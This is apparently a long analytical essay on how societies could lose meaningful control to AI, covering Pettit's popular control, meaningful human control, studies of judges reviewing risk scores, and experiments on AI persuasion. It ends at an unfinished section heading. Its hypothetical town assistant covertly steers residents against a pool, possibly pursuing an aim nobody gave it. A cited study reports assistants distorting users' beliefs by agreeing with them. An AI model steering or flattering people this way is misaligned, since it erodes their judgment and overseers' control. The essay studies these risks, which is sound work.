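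There is a reasonable argument for counting a swamped society as a case of societal subversion. A resident whose objection goes unnoticed among a million machine-written ones has lost their say just as surely as one whose council obeys an algorithm, and AI caused the loss in both cases.

But subversion means that people lose their input because automated systems steer society, and in the swamped court nothing is steering. An earthquake or an epidemic could stop a parliament from sitting and leave people with just as little control, but it would not be governing the country. If the definition covered every such loss, it would no longer distinguish a society that machines direct from one that has stopped working. It seems better to treat disruption as a separate failure. The two should also look different from outside, because steering pushes decisions in a consistent direction, while disruption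 makes them slow or erratic. A flood of comments that all favour one side is harder to classify, since it does push in a direction.

Disruption can still lead to subversion. Suppose an agency that can no longer read its mail buys an AI system to sort it. Officials soon read only the letters that the system puts on top, so the system has some control over which complaints the government hears. Chin and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which people who feel they have lost control overreact and lose more. In their example, a government's AI border monitoring becomes unreliable, so the government sends troops to the border while it makes repairs. The neighbouring state takes this for aggression, which creates a risk of war over a fault that engineers could have fixed.

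### Can anyone control a society?

Some sociologists would reject this discussion because they think nobody can control a society. The idea comes largely from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that society consists of systems of communication, such as law, politics, science and the economy. He called these systems *autopoietic* because each reproduces itself out of its own elements. According to *Mind the Gap!* (2023), which applies Luhmann's theory to AI, this means no social system can steer or determine the operations of another.

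*Reimagining Sociality in the Digital Age* (Neri and Cordeiro, 2025) illustrates how separate these systems are with the video of a Minneapolis police officer murdering George Floyd, which spread online in 2020. In law the video was evidence of misconduct, in the media it was news, and in politics it was a reason to mobilise. Similarly, a parliament might pass a tax to make the country greener, but firms will respond to it as a cost, and parliament can't make them share its goal.

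Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec made a version of this argument in 2025, and Chin and colleagues reply to it. Watson and Brezovec compare political systems to "turbulent ecologies" and argue that outsiders can disturb such a system but never command it. They regard control as a fantasy that is now collapsing. They recommend "attunement" instead, intervening in ways that suit the system's own logic.

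Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they call control. Someone who is attuned to a system watches how it works, changes the conditions around it and nudges it. A delivery company can't operate its drivers' hands and feet, so it does much the same when it offers them a bonus for meeting a target. If these methods reliably produce the result the company wants, it is in control, though imperfectly. Chin and colleagues therefore think the disagreement is in a sense about framing. They add that if nobody ever counts as being in control, there is no way to describe the difference between a government that can achieve its aims and one that can't.

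That last point is a good one, but the disagreement probably goes deeper than framing. Chin and colleagues take requisite variety from Ashby, and *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) argues that Ashby's framework and the theory of autopoiesis rest on different and often incompatible assumptions. That argument is about biology and may not carry over to parliaments. Still, how reliably a society responds to being nudged is a factual question. If its response depends mostly on its own internal workings, and outsiders can't predict it, nudging it is not a form of control.

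Governments banned CFCs to protect the ozone layer, and the ban had the effect they wanted even though they could not make chemical companies care about the problem. This is evidence against the view that control is impossible. But the ban served a single, unusually measurable goal, so it does not show that anyone can steer the general direction of a society.

If Luhmann's followers are right, their argument applies to machines as well. Neri and Cordeiro treat algorithmic systems as communication systems with their own internal logic. Neither politics nor such a system could command the other. AI could never take control of society from people, because neither would ever have it. But people's influence could still disappear while that of machines grew. Anyone who accepts the objection can therefore still worry about this change, but would have to describe it as a loss of influence rather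 than control.

### Is the definition too broad?

Chin and colleagues say that people lose control all the time and long have. Their examples include missing a train, damaging goods, losing an election and suffering an epidemic. A definition of losing control that covers all of these can't by itself identify a society that has lost control of its direction.

The idea of losing control is more useful when it specifies who has lost control and over which goals. When a government loses an election, its ministers lose control of their programme, but the voters have exercised control over the ministers. For a society's direction, the relevant group is its people and the relevant goals are the large ones near the top of the hierarchy, which excludes minor losses of control such as missing a train.

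Chin and colleagues also care more about whether control comes back than about whether it fails. They borrow a distinction from the mathematics of stability between failures that die away and failures that grow. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with AI, found that service had got worse, and began hiring people again. Klarna could presumably do this because people still knew how to do the job. A society that had let all such skills disappear would find it much harder to recover from the same mistake.

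In another respect the definition is too generous, because an entity can stay in control by choosing less ambitious goals. Chin and colleagues express the definition as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control if every pair of goal and system it actually chooses gets a "yes".

The members of a town council might learn which motions its AI systems will carry out without trouble, and stop proposing anything else. Everything they asked for would then happen. The rule against foregone conclusions excludes some of these outcomes, because if the buses would run on time whatever the council said, the council does not control the buses. But the members might still choose the colour of the bus shelters. The colour is not a foregone conclusion, and they would reliably get the one they want, so the function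 would give "yes" every time.

The definition therefore needs some measure of how many goals a society could achieve if it tried, and how large those goals could be. Chin and colleagues come close to this when they observe that a person who becomes richer can plausibly aim for more. Conversely, a society might meet every target it set while the range of targets open to it shrank. Detecting this would require knowing what people could achieve before AI, but historians and political scientists disagree about how much influence ordinary people have ever had.

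## What makes human input meaningful rather than ceremonial?

By the end of the town council example, the human members still vote on every budget, and every year they approve the AI system's recommendation. Someone who read only the minutes could not tell whether the members run the town. The minutes would look the same whether they had checked each budget carefully and found it excellent or had stopped reading the budgets years ago.

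The council's formal authority isn't enough to make its input meaningful, since its members can't tell what a change to the budget would do. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a similar problem among officials who make the final decision after getting an algorithm's advice. They keep their authority, but the system can still shift their attention, confidence and sense of who is responsible. People can also have influence without formal authority. The town's residents have no vote on the budget, but the council may keep the library open to avoid an angry hearing.

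People's approval of a result is weak evidence that their input mattered, since they might be delighted with a budget they would have got whatever they thought. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, imagines a committee that runs a state and decides everything on grounds that all citizens consider relevant. The citizens have little to complain about in the decisions themselves, but Pettit argues that the committee still dominates them because nothing forces it to decide this way.

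People can also dislike a result that is under their control. In another of Pettit's examples, someone who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips gives a friend their passport, with instructions to return it only at a week's notice. When the owner asks for it on a Friday, the friend refuses. The owner doesn't get what they want that day, but the friend isn't dominating them, because the owner set the terms. A town might bind itself to a spending limit in the same way and resent it in a bad year.

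Human input is meaningful if people would have got a different outcome had they wanted one. Suppose a council approves a budget that cuts the town's swimming pool. The members' approval made a real difference if, had they wanted to keep the pool, they would have got a workable budget that included it, but it was ceremonial if they would have ended up with the same budget anyway.

### Pettit's conditions for popular control

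In *On the People's Terms* (2012), his fullest account of how a people can control its government, Pettit requires people's influence to push government in a direction they accept and to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious.

Influence is *individualised* if each citizen has a share of it. Voting can't guarantee this, because a religious or ethnic minority may lose every vote. A commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, calls this the sticky minority problem. Pettit argues that individuals must also be able to contest decisions, for example in the courts. The few residents who depend on home care will never outvote everyone else, but they could have a right to make the council answer their complaints.

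Influence is *unconditioned* if it doesn't depend on someone else's goodwill. Pettit thinks this requires citizens who are ready to resist. If the town's supplier passes the council's requests on to the budget system only because it chooses to, the council's influence is conditional, even if the supplier has never refused.

Influence is *efficacious* if it constrains government strongly enough. Any government needs some discretion, so Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, proposes a test for when it has too much. People who lose out from a decision should have good reason to regard it as tough luck, with no hostile or indifferent will behind it. According to Pettit, they do if the system forces government to register and balance rival claims, including theirs. A council's decision to cut the bus on a resident's street might pass this test if the council had to weigh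 her street's case along with everyone else's. Whether she felt resentful would not be decisive, since Pettit holds that people can be under another's power without knowing it.

The requirement of an acceptable direction is harder to meet. Ingham doubts that a divided society could agree on one, and points out that the institutions Pettit describes exclude only policies that break a norm everyone shares. These institutions could therefore allow a policy that everyone objects to, if each person's objection rests on a norm that some of the others reject.

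Ingham also shows that the filter can make government respond to people in the wrong direction. In an adapted version of his example, a town has two districts, North and South, and three possible budgets, A, B and C. The council likes C best, then A, then B, but it is not allowed to break a norm that both districts accept.

At first, both districts accept a norm that permits only A or B, and South also accepts one that permits only B. The council therefore chooses A, which South finds unacceptable. South then replaces both norms with one that permits only A, so it now wants what the council is doing. But the districts no longer share any norm that excludes C, so the council switches to C.

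South's change of mind moved the outcome in the opposite direction to the one South wanted. Ingham proves that popular control on Pettit's model will sometimes backfire in this way unless a single citizen's views determine government policy. Input is therefore meaningful only if outcomes both depend on what people want and move in the direction they want.

### How can millions of people control anything?

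A company has procedures for forming intentions and carrying them out, but the people of a country don't. If the people control their officials, it is only because they could join together to protest or vote them out. Critics of Pettit's approach, notably the philosopher Thomas Simpson, argue that this creates a dilemma. If a group has power merely because its members could coordinate, then the diners in any restaurant have the power to stop a stranger from coming in, and everyone lives surrounded by potential oppressors. If the possibility of coordinating is not enough, it is unclear why the people have power over their officials.

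Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, reply that a group has an ability only if its members would actually act together when each of them wanted the result and cared enough about it. They use a model from game theory, which can be adapted to the town council. Its three human members can pass a budget that includes the pool, but only if all three vote for it. Suppose that saving the pool is worth 10 to each member and that preparing and defending the new budget costs each of them 3. If all three act, each ends up with

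10 − 3 = 7.

A member loses 3 by acting without the other two, and nothing by not acting. So it makes sense for each member to do whatever they expect the other two to do. This is true even if the pool is worth 1,000 to each of them, so three people who all badly want the pool can still let it close.

Ingham and Lovett call a group a *team* if it would overcome this problem and a *mere multitude* if it would not. The diners are normally a mere multitude. Citizens of a well-run republic are a latent team, because their institutions and political culture give them reason to expect that others will join them against an official who abuses power. People under traditional European monarchies could in principle have revolted at any time, but they usually had no way to coordinate and rarely succeeded.

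This reply seems right, but it implies that the council can gradually lose the control that made its approval meaningful, just by approving good budgets out of habit. A team can become a multitude without any change in the rules. After ten years of unanimous approval, a member who wants the pool back has no reason to think that anyone else would support the attempt.

Ingham and Lovett's account also relies on threats. Citizens control officials who care about keeping office and staying out of prison, and the account sets aside the rare official who doesn't. An AI system might not care about either. Voters would then have to put pressure on the people who run it, or those people would have to build it to respond to the voters' reasons.

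### Tracking and tracing

Engineers and philosophers have worked on how to build such systems under the name "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments agreed that humans should stay in control of these weapons, but few people could say exactly what this meant.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that meaningful human control requires more than having a person "in the loop". Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is part of the process, but has too little information and too few options to control it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

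A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking the wrong thing with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did so very reliably, but only by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

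A budget system could go wrong in the same way. If residents mostly want what is cheapest, a system that only minimises costs will keep producing budgets they like. Nobody would find out it was ignoring their wishes until residents wanted something expensive.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. In one of the paper's cases, programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the condition. The town would have the same problem if the supplier's engineers knew that the system's revenue forecasts were unreliable but the council members, who answer for the budget,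 did not.

Neither condition requires a human to approve every action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can in principle control a system from a distance in space and time, through how they design it and the limits they put on its use.

### From a weapon to a society

Tracking transfers fairly well from weapons to politics, because it requires outcomes to vary with people's reasons, which is close to what Pettit requires of a government. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, as long as the reasons are human and relevant. They could be those of designers, commanders or legislators. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control over it and is to blame for the result. A dictator with obedient machines could therefore satisfy both conditions. This is reasonable in war, where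 a main purpose of requiring meaningful control is to ensure that someone is responsible. A society also needs something like Pettit's requirement that everyone has a share of the influence.

Tracing has to be looser for a whole government, since nobody understands all of it. A more realistic requirement is that someone can explain each important decision and answer for it. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes roughly this for the United States. It recommends that decisions made with AI stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest.

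The second half of that proposal matters as much as the first. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The Stimson Center reports that a legal challenge to it failed in Wisconsin's supreme court, although the court acknowledged that the program was opaque. Everyone knows which judge passed the sentence, but the defendant can't examine how the program arrived at its score. A theory of meaningful input is mainly concerned with the people a decision affects, but *The Illusion of Opting* observes that research on human oversight has paid less attention to them than to the professionals who use the systems.

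Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens wish, and he dismisses it for two reasons. The first is that no robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's interests changed. That prediction looks less safe now than it did in 2019. The second reason doesn't depend on how capable the robot is. People would need some way to question the arrangement and decide whether to keep it, or later generations would live under the will of whoever installed the robot. A society that could get anything it wished for except a different system of government would still lack an important kind of input.

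### What happens when officials review algorithmic advice?

Most governments that use algorithms for serious decisions rely on a human to review the output. A common fear is that reviewers will show *automation bias*, deferring to a machine even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study of flight crews who followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was there. People can also trust algorithms too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its advice even though it still outperforms the human alternative.

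Some of the best evidence on real officials comes from American courts, where judges receive scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and found that judges often override recommendations based on the scores. The scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. There is little evidence on when overriding makes a decision better or worse. In Kentucky, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges changed their decisions in response to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their old habits.

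Randomised trials are the clearest way to measure the effect of advice, because the cases with and without it are otherwise alike on average. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what it calls the first such trial of risk scores in a working court. In randomly selected cases, the judge making the initial release decision received the defendant's scores and a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) finds that, in a randomised trial, a pretrial risk tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. The judge's input was useful in that court, but one judge is limited evidence about officials in general.

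An experiment in Italy and Germany gives less reason for confidence in human review. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination.

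EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission unit that described the project, reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. They didn't respond differently to good and bad advice. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also cites, had a worse result, as people who monitored an algorithm were *less* likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. These experiments support the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning in EDPS (2025), its guidance on human oversight, that just including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

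The implications of the court studies for more capable AI are less clear. Most risk tools now in use are simple statistical formulas. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment, combines nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools whose scores on a standard measure of predictive accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not, such a tool would give the first the higher risk score about two times in three. Judges also see things the tools don't, such as signs of remorse, so they have good reasons to disagree with the tools. They might behave very differently with an adviser that was nearly always right.

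### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

A low override rate doesn't show whether people are reviewing an AI system's advice carefully. Attentive reviewers would override the advice less often if it got much better, but so would reviewers who had given up. Suppose the system sends a council 100 proposals, 2 of which careful readers would reject. A council that reads them all carefully rejects those 2. A council that reads none of them but rejects 2 at random to look independent has the same override rate of 2%. A council that approves everything has a rate of 0%, which is only slightly lower.

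If the proposals got worse and 20 of the next 100 contained serious errors, the careful council would reject about 20 and the careless one would still reject about 2. Checking whether overrides increase when the advice gets worse is therefore more informative than counting them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt their careers. Someone could also slip such cases into a council's ordinary work to check whether anyone is reading the proposals.

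A high override rate is ambiguous too, because people may be exercising judgment or may distrust machines and reject good and bad advice alike. The professionals in the European experiment ignored most of the advice, but this did not make them effective overseers.

People can also have real control that they seldom use. Pettit counts citizens who stand ready to protest as exercising a form of control, because officials who expect a protest will try not to provoke one. A council might never need to reject a budget, because the staff who instruct the AI system know what its members would refuse to pass. But people are truly ready to act only if they would know when something had gone wrong and, as Ingham and Lovett's model shows, expect others to act as well.

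### Three tests of meaningful input

The following tests apply to an electorate or a ministry as well as to a council. Failing any one of them is a serious reason to think that people's input is ceremonial. The tests do not cover how people's wishes were formed, and a system that shaped those wishes could make the first test much easier to pass.

- Would the outcome have been different, and closer to what people wanted, if enough of them had wanted something else and cared enough to act? This is the counterfactual test. The town council fails it if its members would have approved the same budget even if all of them had wanted the pool.
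- Could the people affected understand the decision well enough to contest it, before someone with the power to change it? They don't need to understand the software. A swimmer does need to be able to find out that the pool closed because it loses money, and to argue that this is a bad reason.
- Were there real alternatives? Agenda control can leave people with a free choice among options that hardly differ. A real alternative is also one that the town could carry out, so a right to reject the budget is worth little if the only other choice is to have no budget at all.

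## If machines shape what people want, does their input still count?

A town council's decision could pass all three tests and still not really be the town's own. Suppose the residents all talk to the same AI assistant every day, mostly about recipes and homework but occasionally about the town. When the swimming pool comes up, the assistant usually mentions its cost and seldom its benefits. Everything it says is true. Ten years later, few residents want the pool. The council debates several workable budgets, including one that keeps the pool open, then votes to close it, and the residents are pleased.

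This case passes the counterfactual test, because the pool would have stayed open if enough people had wanted it. But the test covers only the link between what people want and what happens. A car's steering wheel would also pass, since the car would have gone somewhere else if the wheel had turned, even though the driver decides where the car goes. If the assistant produced the residents' preferences, the outcome depended on the assistant, and the residents only passed on its influence.

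Such wants may still count. Parents, schools, parties and newspapers all shape what people want, so if a want counted only when nobody else had influenced it, no election would ever have counted. The open question is how, if at all, the assistant differs from a schoolteacher.

### Lukes and the power to shape desires

The best-known account of this kind of influence is in *Power*, first published in 1974, where the social theorist Steven Lukes (2005) describes three dimensions of power. One is getting your way when people openly disagree, and another is keeping an issue off the agenda. The third is shaping what people want, so that no disagreement arises. Lukes suggests that this is the supreme exercise of power, and allows that the powerful may do it without meaning to.

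Lukes needs some idea of what is good for people before he can call this power over them rather than education. He discusses Gary, Indiana, a steel town that was slow to act on its air pollution. He thinks it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, even if the residents did not complain. On this view, parents who teach a child to like vegetables are doing nothing wrong, while a newspaper that talks its readers out of wanting clean air is exercising power against their interests.

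Critics object that this leaves too much to the observer. As Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013) explains, Lukes defines interests by hypothetical desires, so somebody has to decide what people would want if power were not at work. It is easy to decide that they would not want to be poisoned, but much harder to decide whether they would want a swimming pool, since a sensible person might prefer lower taxes. Most choices about a society's direction are more like the pool, and an expert who overruled residents in the name of their real interests would also take away their input.

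### Elster's sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how wants can change without anyone persuading anyone. He used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such wants *adaptive preferences*. People unknowingly stop wanting what they can't have, which is different from deliberately learning to live with less.

If the AI system that drafts a town's budgets never includes a pool, residents may gradually stop caring about having one, even if nobody argues against it. Their preferences would then be adaptive. Elster doubted that rulers could reliably plant desires in their subjects, as Lukes's account seemed to require, and he pointed out that people can resign themselves to their situation on their own. An AI system could therefore change what a society wants without having that as a goal.

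Elster's account deals quite well with parents and schools. A teacher who introduces a child to music adds to what the child can choose, but a girl who gives up on university because nobody from her village has ever gone has adapted her preferences to the options she seems to have. The two can be roughly told apart because an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option comes back, while a preference based on experience of both options tends to last. The town could propose a budget that includes a pool and see whether anyone's interest revived.

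However, this does not help with the assistant, because it took away no options. The residents who stopped wanting the pool could have kept it at any time.

### Does it matter where a want came from?

Other philosophers look at how a person came to want something. Alfred Mele imagined two people with identical values, one of whom developed them over a lifetime while the other acquired them overnight from brainwashers. Both approve of their values equally, so if only the first is autonomous, the difference must lie in their pasts.

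In 1991, John Christman proposed a test for whether a desire is a person's own. The person must not have resisted the process that produced the desire, or would not have resisted it had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on the process without self-deception or anything that impairs their reflection. Most people's upbringing would probably pass, at least in large part. Many adults, for example, can see that they support a political party because their parents did, and they don't object to having been influenced in this way.

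People judge their upbringing by standards they got from it, so someone raised in a closed sect may look back and approve of everything. Christman's extra conditions are meant to exclude such cases, but it is hard to say when reflection is clear enough without deciding in advance which conclusions are acceptable.

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, put similar weight on what people would endorse. They define cognitive autonomy as the capacity to shape one's beliefs and actions in ways one would endorse under favourable conditions for deliberation. They accept that nobody's beliefs are entirely self-made and that autonomy is compatible with many kinds of influence, but they think it excludes manipulation by AI companions designed to manipulate. That covers a companion built to radicalise lonely people, but it may not cover the town's assistant, which might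 have acquired its habit of mentioning costs by accident.

### How well can machines change people's minds?

This matters in practice because machines are very good at persuading people in a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

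The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved people by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21 pence.

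The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The models did no better than debaters with extra coaching when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to roughly human speed and length. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

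The effects also faded. When the team contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team also detected no effect on a new donation.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the town's assistant. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary one followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted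 them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an argument about politics. Their study is good evidence against the idea that a few hidden remarks can greatly change public opinion, but weaker evidence about what ten years of such remarks would do. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect was presumably still fresh, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that much of it would fade.

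The design also differs from the steering of a society because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought. It pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so even a large effect would have partly cancelled out across the population, whereas the town's assistant pushed everyone the same way.

### From one conversation to a whole society

To change a country's mind, a persuader also has to reach people. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at Vector Political, an American firm that trains AI agents to talk to voters, said that more than 3 million text messages had led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2%. If each message went to a different person and each conversation worked as well as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average shift among everyone the firm texted would be

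0.012 × 12.9 ≈ 0.15 points,

and only about 0.02 points some months later.

The results of the American midterm elections of November 2026 fit with this. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, sponsors spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly for Republicans. The Democrats won easily, and their winners included two candidates whom such advertisements had attacked. An election result has many causes, so this does not show that the advertisements had no effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that, despite the results in experiments, there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world.

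The failure of advertisements would not reassure Lazar and Cuéllar much, because they argue that one-way messages have always been a poor way to manipulate people. They think relationships work much better, since people listen to those they trust and want to please. Winning someone's trust used to take too much labour to do at scale, but an AI companion can do it at almost no cost. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well this would work. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is only a partial test, because people used the chatbot for eight weeks but may not have become fond of it.

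Changing people's opinions doesn't always change what they want. Someone who wants children to learn to swim might come to believe that the pool is a bad way to teach them, but still want them to learn. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information, so their results are mostly about opinions of this sort. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, AI models did much worse when they had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. People who change their minds because of evidence are using their judgment, although their judgment may mislead them if they can't tell good evidence from bad.

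### What happens in ordinary conversations?

Experiments of this kind test persuaders on people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied how people already use an assistant. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". It concerns individuals in particular situations, while Bales's categories concern the power of humanity as a whole.

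Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind was much more common in some topics, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and roughly 5% of those about society and culture. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the assistant wrote and then regretting it.

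People usually asked for this. They wanted the assistant to confirm a suspicion, judge whether a partner was abusive or write the message for them, and they seldom pushed back. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values.

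In one of the study's examples, a person who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, the government receives a distorted version of their input, even though what they want hasn't changed.

The study has clear limits as evidence about steering a society. It covers one company's product and looks at conversations separately, so it could not follow anyone over time, and it could not directly observe people's values. More importantly, the assistant most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed. An assistant that tells every user they are right pushes them in many different directions, which might make a society harder to govern but would not move it towards any particular goal.

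### How are machines different from parents and newspapers?

One possible difference is that the assistant's influence is hidden. People know that a party's leaflet comes from a party, but the town's residents don't know that their assistant tends to mention costs. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them.

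AI persuasion does not seem to depend on concealment, though. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation had by far the larger effect. Participants in *Just the Facts* who learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them still reduced their belief in a conspiracy theory by 9 points on average, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a survey of 1,601 Americans in which policy arguments were about equally persuasive whether or not they were labelled as written by AI.

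Hidden influence may work better on small decisions that people make on the spot. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search engine or an AI model, without telling them that some of the books were sponsored (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). When a model promoted the sponsored books, about 61% of people chose one, nearly three times the rate with ordinary search. But choosing a free book is very different from deciding how a country should develop.

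The better reason to object to concealment is that people can't challenge an influence they don't know about, or ask anyone to stop it. A label would not stop the assistant from influencing the residents, but it would let them object to that influence at the next hearing.

Scale is a less helpful distinction. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, but compulsory schooling also reaches nearly every child, for a decade or more, and most people do not think this invalidates the votes those children cast as adults.

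A common source matters more. Parents disagree with one another, and so do newspapers, and much of their influence cancels out. Suppose that 100 newspapers with equal readerships each shift their own readers' opinion by 1 point, in directions that have nothing to do with one another. The typical shift in the whole country's average opinion is then only

1 / √100 = 0.1 points.

A single assistant that moved everyone by 1 point in the same direction would have ten times the effect. The real difference is smaller, because newspapers often lean the same way. Still, an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues measured could decide a close referendum if it all went in one direction.

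ChatGPT provides a mild example of how a shared source can change for everyone at once. Princeton researchers had people in five American states ask it election questions from their own accounts before and after the 2026 midterms. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited an official source of voting information before the election, and none did afterwards. ChatGPT also named a candidate who matched the user's priorities slightly more often, in 34 of 616 answers compared with 2 of 576 before. The answers didn't become more partisan overall, and personalisation tilted them slightly towards the user's own party rather than pushing everyone the same way.

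Still, a national school curriculum is also a common source, and it can be fairly innocent. Voters can read it, argue about it and elect a government that will change it. This suggests combining a common source with the remaining candidate, whether people would endorse the influence if they learned of it. Approval at the time is not enough, because Sharma and colleagues found that people gave good ratings even to conversations that seemed to have misled them. People would need to know how the assistant had shaped their views and to hear from someone who disagreed with it.

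Some residents would be grateful to learn that their assistant had made them more careful with public money, while others would be furious. For a society, it therefore seems more useful to apply the counterfactual test to the influence itself. If enough people learned what the assistant was doing and objected, would it change, or could they easily switch to another? Parents pass reasonably well, since children grow up, argue and leave. Newspapers pass if readers have others to choose from. The town's assistant fails if nobody can find out what it encourages or if the whole town depends on it.

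This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an assistant that shaped people's wants could also shape whether they objected to it. Asking them would reveal very little. It would be more informative to give a random group a different assistant and see whether their views diverge, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. But this works only while there are people the first assistant has not already influenced, and the ordinary chatbot used for comparison may have leanings of its own.

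## Who is steering: a machine, its owners or no one?

Suppose the town's residents learn that their assistant mentions the swimming pool's cost far more often than its benefits, and ask who decided this. An investigator could find any of four explanations.

The owner of the company that supplies the assistant may want the land under the pool, and may have told the assistant to turn people against the pool. Or the assistant may have an aim that nobody gave it, such as freeing up public money for more computers. Several systems may also have reinforced one another's effects, with the assistant repeating the budget papers, the budget system cutting whatever residents don't defend, and the insurer's system raising the premium as attendance falls. Or an employee of the supplier may have written into the assistant's guidelines that it should be careful with public money, without thinking about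 pools.

The residents would see the same closed pool in every case, but the cause would differ and might not be a machine. To tell the cases apart, they would need some idea of when a machine is an agent and when it is only a tool.

### What makes something an agent?

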